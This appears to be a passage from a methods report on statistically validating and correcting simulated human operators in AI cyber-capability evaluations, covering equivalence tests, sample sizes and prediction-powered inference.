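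McNemar's test is the usual test for paired yes-or-no results. *TRIAGE*, a guide to assessing clinical AI, explains that the test uses only the pairs whose results differ. Here those pairs split 8 to 4. If both kinds of session were equally likely to succeed, a split at least that uneven, in either direction, would occur 39% of the time (p = 0.39). The evaluator could truthfully report "no significant difference", even though the 90% confidence interval for the simulation error runs from about −4 to +24 points and so doesn't rule out an error of 20 points. With a smaller study, it would be even easier to get a non-significant result.

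Guo and colleagues reason this way when they pool the ratings of 4 returning participants with those of 12 new ones because tests found no significant difference between the groups. With only four people in one group, the tests could have missed a large difference. For two of the six questions, the paper reports only that p was above 0.01, so the difference may have been significant at the usual 0.05 level.

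An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the simulator. The evaluator first chooses a margin Δ, the largest simulation error that would be acceptable, and then runs two one-sided tests. One has to reject the possibility that the true error is −Δ or lower, and the other that it is +Δ or higher. If each test allows a 5% chance of a false result, this is the same as requiring the whole 90% confidence interval to lie between −Δ and +Δ. For n independent pairs, the interval is approximately

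d ± 1.645 × √((q − d²) / n)

where d is the observed simulation error and q is the share of pairs whose results differ. The 40 pairs above clearly fail with a margin of 10 points.

In a very large study, by contrast, a simulator can pass despite a statistically significant difference. With 2,000 pairs, q at 30% and an observed error of 3 points, the interval runs from about 1 to 5 points. This excludes zero, but the error is small enough to accept.

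The margin has to be well below the steering gain, which is the amount by which human operators raise an agent's success rate. If that gain is only 6 points, a simulated operator that sends no messages has an error of −6 points and could pass a test with a 10-point margin. The right margin also depends on the base rate, since 10 points is half of a 20% success rate but only a sixth of a 60% one. *The Role of Outcome Response Rate in Planning Biosimilar Studies*, which concerns near-copies of biological drugs, shows that a fixed margin in percentage points corresponds to a different ratio margin at each response rate.

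### How many human sessions it takes

Suppose that outcomes differ in 30% of pairs, the true simulation error is zero and the margin is 10 points. For an 80% chance of passing, the number of independent pairs must be at least

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × q / Δ² = 8.56 × 0.30 / 0.10² ≈ 257

The 1.645 comes from the 5% one-sided tests. The 1.282 comes from the 80% power, which leaves a 10% chance of failing on each side.

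The 30% is a plausible assumption. Dou and colleagues had 34 cases in which two people worked on the same mathematics problem with the same AI tutor. In 35.3% of them, one person reached the right answer and the other didn't. The table shows how the requirement changes if only one assumption changes.

| Change | Pairs needed |
|---|---:|
| None | 257 |
| Outcomes differ in 35.3% of pairs | 303 |
| Each one-sided test allows a 0.5% error | 447 |
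| The true simulation error is 5 points | 736 |
| The margin is 5 points | 1,028 |

The 0.5% figure is the threshold that *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets for new causal claims. The last two rows are more worrying because a simulator that is slightly wrong but still within the margin needs almost three times as many pairs to pass, and the evaluator would have to use a small margin if the steering gain were small.

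Forty tasks with one pair each are far too few. Even if the human and simulated success rates were equal, the interval would be ±14 points, wider than the margin, so the simulator couldn't pass. With equal rates, it would need at least 82 pairs to pass.

Simulated runs are cheap, so each task can be run many times. If the simulator and the human operators have the same chance of success on every task, averaging many simulated runs per task removes about half of the variance and reduces the number of human sessions needed from 257 to about 129. With 40 human sessions, though, the interval would still be just over ±10 points even if the observed success rates were equal.

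The calculation also assumes that the pairs are independent, which ideally means a different operator and a different task each time. Five sessions steered by the same person tell us less than five sessions steered by five people. If each operator or task contributes m pairs, and the results of those pairs have a correlation of ρ, then

effective number of pairs = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

With five sessions per operator and a correlation of 0.1, the study needs 360 pairs and 72 operators. Repeating tasks also increases the number of pairs needed. With 40 tasks and a correlation of 0.1 within each task, the evaluator needs 17 pairs per task, or 680 in total. At 0.2, the effective number of independent pairs can't exceed 40 / 0.2 = 200, however many operators take part. This limit applies to claims about similar tasks in general. An evaluator who cares only about those 40 tasks can get past it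 by adding operators, but the results won't be evidence about other tasks.

At $100 to $300 an hour, 257 one-hour human sessions would cost about $26,000 to $77,000. The trials that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees had a median of 110 participants, so a validation study of this size would be large but not unprecedented.

### Problems that trials with people have already met

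Paskov and colleagues conducted their interviews in July and August 2025, covering 16 trials, including some on cybersecurity. Several of the difficulties would also affect a validation study.

**Changing models.** A researcher planning a cyber trial noticed that a publicly available model had begun to refuse more requests under the same name. If this happened between the human and simulated sessions, the change would look like simulation error. Interviewees suggested asking providers to guarantee a fixed version for the length of the study. The evaluator can also rerun a few autonomous tasks each week to detect changes.

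**Uneven skill with AI.** A complete novice may get little from a model today and much more after six months of practice. Interviewees suggested measuring people's experience and balancing it across groups, or giving everyone some training. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for evaluations of chemical and biological risk, notes that training reduces variation among participants but can also introduce confounding. When testing a simulated operator, if the training teaches people the same habits that the simulator's instructions describe, the two will agree better than they would outside the study. Training also changes the population, because participants who have been taught to steer agents are no longer complete novices.

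Participants in a control group may use AI even when they aren't supposed to. In a validation study, a human operator might paste the agent's output into a chatbot and pass on its advice. The session is then partly simulated, which makes the simulator look more accurate than it is. Interviewees' remedies included restricted laptops, blocked websites and an amnesty after the study, so that people could admit to breaking the rules without penalty. However, many professionals now use chatbots at work, so banning them could make the human group unrealistic. The evaluator's rule on chatbot use therefore helps define which population of operators the human group represents.

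Operators who are colleagues may also share what they know, such as where a task's weakness is. The evaluator could assign whole teams to the same set of tasks, or schedule colleagues to attempt a task at the same time.

### When the validation expires

A passing result applies only to the agent, simulator, tasks and people in the study. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* similarly treats the result of a single trial as evidence about one configuration, not about AI in general.

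New agents are the most awkward case, because a simulated operator is meant to test them without recruiting people again, and a full validation for each one would defeat that purpose. The best compromise is probably to validate the simulator with several agents of different strengths, check whether its error grows or shrinks as the agents improve, and then run a small human check on each new agent. Thirty pairs would give a 95% confidence interval of about ±20 points, which is narrow enough to detect a serious failure but not a moderate one. If the new agent solves nearly every task alone, even an operator that says nothing will pass, so the evaluator will need harder tasks to test the simulator.

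Limited evidence suggests that some results carry over to a different agent. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* replaced its GPT-5.2 agent with Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the ranking of simulators by their resemblance to people stayed largely the same. But the error in the success rate could still have changed.

Evaluators need to repeat the full test for each new simulator, including a new version of the same model or the same model with substantially changed instructions or private notes. Providers retire models, so an evaluator who relies on a hosted model may be forced to switch and retest.

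**A new type of task** also requires a new validation. Kim and colleagues ranked GPT-6 Sol first of five agents on tasks where the user's requests didn't depend on what happened during the session, and fourth on tasks where they did. A simulator validated on short CTF tasks could similarly fail on a long cyber range, where the operator has to remember old findings and decide when to abandon a route.

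The human operators change too. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues said that the same people would perform differently six months later because they would be more used to language models. A validation therefore needs an expiry date even if the agent, the simulator and the tasks stay the same.

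## Correcting simulated results with a small number of human sessions

A simulated operator may need several hundred human sessions to pass an equivalence test, and the result soon becomes outdated. Even a pass with a 10-point margin allows an error of several points in every later score. An evaluator can instead assume that the simulator is wrong, use a few human sessions to measure its average error, and subtract that error from the simulated score.

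*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) argues for this approach in the social sciences, where some researchers now use language models in place of survey respondents and experimental participants. It criticizes the common practice of "validate, then simulate", in which researchers show that a model matches people in one study and then rely on the model alone in related ones. The match may not hold in the related studies, especially if the first study was in the model's training data. In a review of 53 such comparisons, only one had tested the model on new scenarios. In a replication of 156 experiments, models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but they also produced significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where people had shown none.

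Small errors can also badly distort results if they correlate with what the researcher is studying. Hullman and colleagues cite a test in which a model's labels were 90% accurate, yet an analysis based on them was off by roughly 30%, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. A simulated operator whose error differs between agents would distort a comparison of those agents in the same way.

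Hullman and colleagues accept uncorrected simulation for exploratory work, such as choosing which experiment to run. For confirmatory work, they recommend statistical calibration, which combines simulated and human data and adjusts for the difference between them. By that standard, an evaluator could use an uncorrected simulated operator to find where an agent gets stuck, but not to decide whether the agent is below a safety threshold.

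### The basic correction

Let Hᵢ be 1 if the agent solves task i with a human operator and 0 if it fails, and let Sᵢ be the same for the simulated operator. Over all the tasks of interest,

average of H = average of S + average of (H − S)

This is true however bad the simulator is. The average of S is cheap to estimate, because the evaluator can simulate many tasks. The average of H − S requires human sessions, but only on a sample of the tasks. With N simulated tasks and n paired ones, the estimate is

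(1/N) × Σⱼ Sⱼ + (1/n) × Σᵢ (Hᵢ − Sᵢ)

Statisticians now call this kind of correction prediction-powered inference. In *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, Mozer (2026) shows that the formula is algebraically the same as one survey statisticians have had since the 1970s.

Suppose an evaluator has 1,060 tasks and picks 60 at random for paired sessions. On the other 1,000, the agent succeeds 62% of the time with the simulated operator. On the 60 paired tasks, it succeeds 45% of the time with people and 60% with the simulator. The corrected estimate is 62 + (45 − 60) = 47%.

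The same calculation can start from the human result. The simulator scored 2 points lower on the paired tasks than on the rest, which suggests that the random draw picked slightly harder tasks. The estimate therefore raises the human score from 45% to 47%, and the 1,000 extra sessions contribute only this adjustment.

Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, give the variance of the estimate. For yes-or-no results, it leads to

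standard error = √( s × (1 − s) / N + (q − d²) / n )

where s is the simulated success rate, q is the share of pairs whose results differ and d is the average gap. If 25% of the pairs differ, this is √(0.62 × 0.38 / 1,000 + (0.25 − 0.15²) / 60), or about 6.3 points. The 60 human sessions alone would give 6.4 points. A thousand simulated sessions have added as much precision as one or two more human ones.

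A better simulator might produce results that differ from people's on only 10% of tasks, with an average gap of 5 points. If people succeed 55% of the time, the standard error is still 6.4 points for the human sessions alone, but about 4.3 points for the corrected estimate. Matching that with people alone would take roughly 133 sessions.

### Why agreement on individual tasks matters

The correction removes the average gap, so a simulator can be useful even if its average is wrong. It needs to succeed and fail on the same tasks as people, or at least to be wrong in a consistent direction. A simulator with exactly the right average that disagreed with people on 40% of tasks would give a standard error of 8.3 points, which is worse than ignoring the simulator. For simulated customers, Kantharuban and Mueller separately compare overall success rates and check whether a simulator reproduces the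 outcomes of individual sessions. An evaluator who plans to correct the score should choose a simulator mainly by how well it reproduces individual outcomes.

Human results are unpredictable, which limits how many human sessions a simulator can replace. If hacking sessions varied as much as the mathematics sessions that Dou and colleagues studied, a simulator that matched people as well as another person does would still get a different result from a person on about 35% of tasks. With one simulated run per task, the basic correction would then make the estimate less precise than using the human sessions alone. Averaging many simulated runs per task would help by giving a probability of success instead of a single result. But even perfect probabilities wouldn't predict how a particular session would go, so at a 45% success rate, 60 human sessions plus the simulator would be only about as informative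 as 84 human sessions alone.

Disagreement can be as low as 10% when the agent nearly always solves some tasks and nearly always fails the rest, but an operator makes little difference on such tasks. A simulator saves the fewest human sessions on the tasks that are most informative about steering, where the agent succeeds only sometimes.

Published gains have mostly been small. Hullman and colleagues describe a study of moral dilemmas that added 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 human ones and achieved the precision of at most 11,275 human decisions. Another study, with 100 human survey responses, gained up to 14%. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) reports a larger gain in one setting, comparable to adding nearly 50% more participants. None of these studies involved hacking, so they show only that the size of the gain varies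 a lot.

The financial savings are even smaller. AISI puts the cost of a long autonomous run at about $10, so 1,000 simulated sessions would cost at least $10,000. In the first example, these sessions replace one or two hours of a tester's time, worth at most $600. In the second, they replace 73 hours, worth $7,300 to $21,900, so a good simulator might save little more than it costs.

The formula also works with any other prediction in place of S, including the agent's result when it works without an operator. These autonomous runs cost less than simulated sessions and might predict the human results almost as well. An evaluator should therefore try the correction with autonomous runs first, and pay for a simulated operator only if it predicts the human results noticeably better.

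### The weighted version

The basic correction trusts the simulator fully when it adjusts for hard or easy tasks. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, add a weight λ:

estimate = human average + λ × (simulated average on the N tasks − simulated average on the pairs)

With λ = 0 the simulator has no influence, and λ = 1 gives the basic correction. The most precise choice is

λ = Cov(H, S) / ((1 + n/N) × Var(S))

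where Cov(H, S) is the covariance of the human and simulated results. In the first example the best weight is about 0.5, and the estimate becomes 46%. The table gives the standard error for each method, with the equivalent number of human sessions in brackets.

| Simulator | People alone | Basic correction | Weighted correction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Differs on 25% of tasks, 15-point gap | 6.4 points (60) | 6.3 points (61) | 5.5 points (about 80) |
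| Differs on 10% of tasks, 5-point gap | 6.4 points (60) | 4.3 points (133) | 4.0 points (about 150) |

Weighting matters most for the weaker simulator, raising its contribution from almost nothing to the equivalent of about 20 human sessions. As a rule of thumb for planning, Chen and colleagues suggest that when there are many more simulated tasks than human ones, the share of human sessions saved is roughly the squared correlation between the simulated and human results. The squared correlations in these examples are 0.28 and 0.64.

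The table assumes that the evaluator knows the best weight. In practice, the evaluator has to estimate it from the same few pairs, and a poor estimate reduces precision. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) calculated in *No Free Lunch* that, for normally distributed data, weighting is worthwhile only if the correlation is above 1/√(n − 2), which is 0.13 for 60 pairs and 0.24 for 20. Yes-or-no results don't follow that formula exactly, but it gives a rough idea of the correlation needed.

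Estimating the weight and the final score from the same data also makes the result look too certain. In a test on protein data with 20 human-quality labels, Mani and colleagues found that the intervals contained the true value only 87% of the time, less often than intervals from the labels alone. They correct this by splitting the pairs in half, using each half to choose the weight for the other, and averaging the two estimates. This method needs a somewhat higher correlation, about 0.19 for 60 pairs.

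### Choosing the paired tasks

The correction requires, above all, that the paired tasks be a random sample of the tasks of interest. Evaluators will be tempted to give people the short tasks because human time is expensive. Suppose half of the tasks are short and half are long, and the simulator overstates success by 5 points on the short ones and 25 on the long ones. The average error is 15 points, so the right correction would lower a simulated success rate of 62% to 47%. An evaluator who paired only short tasks would subtract 5 points and report 57%. The standard error wouldn't reveal the mistake, since it measures only random sampling variation.

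People can attempt fewer of the long tasks, as long as the evaluator sets each task's chance of being chosen in advance. If a long task is half as likely to be chosen as a short one, each pair from a long task counts twice as much as a pair from a short one. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) gives a version of the correction that uses survey weights to do this. But weighting cannot correct for a kind of task that people never attempted. Losing pairs causes a similar problem, because operators probably abandon the hardest sessions most often.

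The operators, too, should be a fair sample of the population that the score is meant to represent.

The simulator, the agent and their settings must be the same in the paired and unpaired sessions. As in a validation study, the evaluator can't measure the simulator's error with pairs already used to improve it. The correction still works on average if the operator model has memorized solutions to some published tasks, because a random sample will include about the same proportion of those tasks as the full set. The result then applies to that set of tasks, though, and might not hold for new ones.

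A more practical obstacle is that few cyber evaluations have 1,000 tasks. AISI's CTF set has 71 and Cybench has 40. Running 40 tasks 25 times each produces 1,000 sessions, but still only 40 tasks. Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, derive a formula for the value of repeated runs under simplifying assumptions:

effective number of tasks = m / (1 + r/K)

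Here m is the number of tasks, K is the number of runs per task, and r is the ratio of the random variation between runs of one task to the variation between tasks. If r is 1.5, running each of 40 tasks once gives as much information as 16 tasks with no random variation between runs. Five runs per task raise this to 31 tasks and 25 runs raise it to 38, but more runs can never raise it above 40.

If people attempt all 40 tasks, the two simulated averages cover the same tasks and cancel out, leaving only the human average. A simulated operator can therefore save human sessions only if there are many more tasks than people can attempt, and someone has to write those tasks.

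### Applying an old correction to a new agent

Measuring the gap once and reusing it would be much cheaper. If last year's agent scored 60% with the simulator and 45% with people, an evaluator could subtract 15 points from this year's simulated score and skip the human sessions. Persson and colleagues at Spotify set out the conditions for this kind of correction to work in A/B tests, in which a company shows two versions of a product to randomly chosen users and compares the results. Some companies would like to show the versions to language models instead, and correct the models' answers using past tests with people.

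This requires two assumptions:

- **Surrogacy.** Once we know the model's response and the user's background, knowing which version the user saw tells us nothing more about what the user will do. In other words, the model's response captures everything about the change that matters to people.
- **Comparability.** The relationship between the model's responses and people's responses is the same in the new test as in the data used to learn the correction.

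In a cyber evaluation, the agent corresponds to the product version. Surrogacy would mean that two agents with the same simulated result on the same kind of task also have the same chance of success with human operators. Comparability would mean that a simulated success predicts success with human operators as well this year as it did last year.

A correction estimated with one agent may be wrong for a stronger one. Suppose the new agent scores 85% with the simulated operator, and the old correction predicts 70% with people. If the agent is good at ignoring bad advice, people's mistakes will matter less, and the score with people could be 83%. But if it works too fast for people to follow, while the simulator still reads every line, that score could be 60%. The simulated operator may also act differently with the new agent because of the user drift described earlier.

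Past data can show that surrogacy fails, but not that it will hold for a new agent. Persson and colleagues propose learning the correction on some of the human data and checking whether its average error on the rest is close to zero. A simulator that fails this check is unreliable even for the agents already tested.

Their own trial used headlines from the website Upworthy, which had tested them on real readers. In 417 tests that compared a headline phrased as a question with one that wasn't, the question lowered the click rate by 0.116 percentage points. GPT-4o-mini's raw predictions gave a drop of 0.045 points, or 39% of the real effect. Correcting them with two flexible machine-learning methods gave drops of 0.079 and 0.072 points. The paper says the correction closes the gap because the remaining differences were within sampling error, but the corrected effects were still about a third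 smaller than the real one. Headlines were also an easy case. Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?* calls them nearly ideal because only the text changes and each reader either clicks or doesn't.

Some evidence supports reusing old data. Hut and Masoero (2026), in *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?*, compared simulated shoppers with 67 real marketing tests and found that the simulation greatly exaggerated the effects. In 16 tests, they then corrected the simulation using the same customers' behavior from before each test, which reduced the squared error by a factor of about 77. An old correction can evidently help when the people stay the same and the change is as small as a new banner. Moving to a much more capable agent is a bigger change, and it alters what the operator has to respond to.

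An evaluator would also need a record of how the gap behaved across many agents. Schultzberg (2026) points out in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* that a single past comparison can't show whether a relationship is stable or peculiar to that case. The paper's worked example assumes 200 past product changes, whereas a cyber evaluator might have human sessions with three or four agents. Even a long record may not be enough. Across 183 changes from the Upworthy archive, the offline measure was so weakly related to readers' behavior that Schultzberg's decision rule required testing every change with people.

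Schultzberg also warns that a company that stops collecting human results cannot tell whether the relationship between simulated and human results has changed, and recommends continuing to test a random share of cases with people. A cyber evaluator following this advice would run some randomly chosen human sessions with each new agent. The evaluator could then calculate a new correction from those sessions and would have little reason to rely on the old one.

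The number of human sessions to run depends on how serious a wrong decision would be. Persson and colleagues weigh the price of each human observation against the expected loss from a bad decision. They would skip new human data only for low-stakes changes that pass the checks on past data, and would rely almost entirely on people when a change is both unfamiliar and high-stakes. A new model close to a capability threshold falls into the second group.
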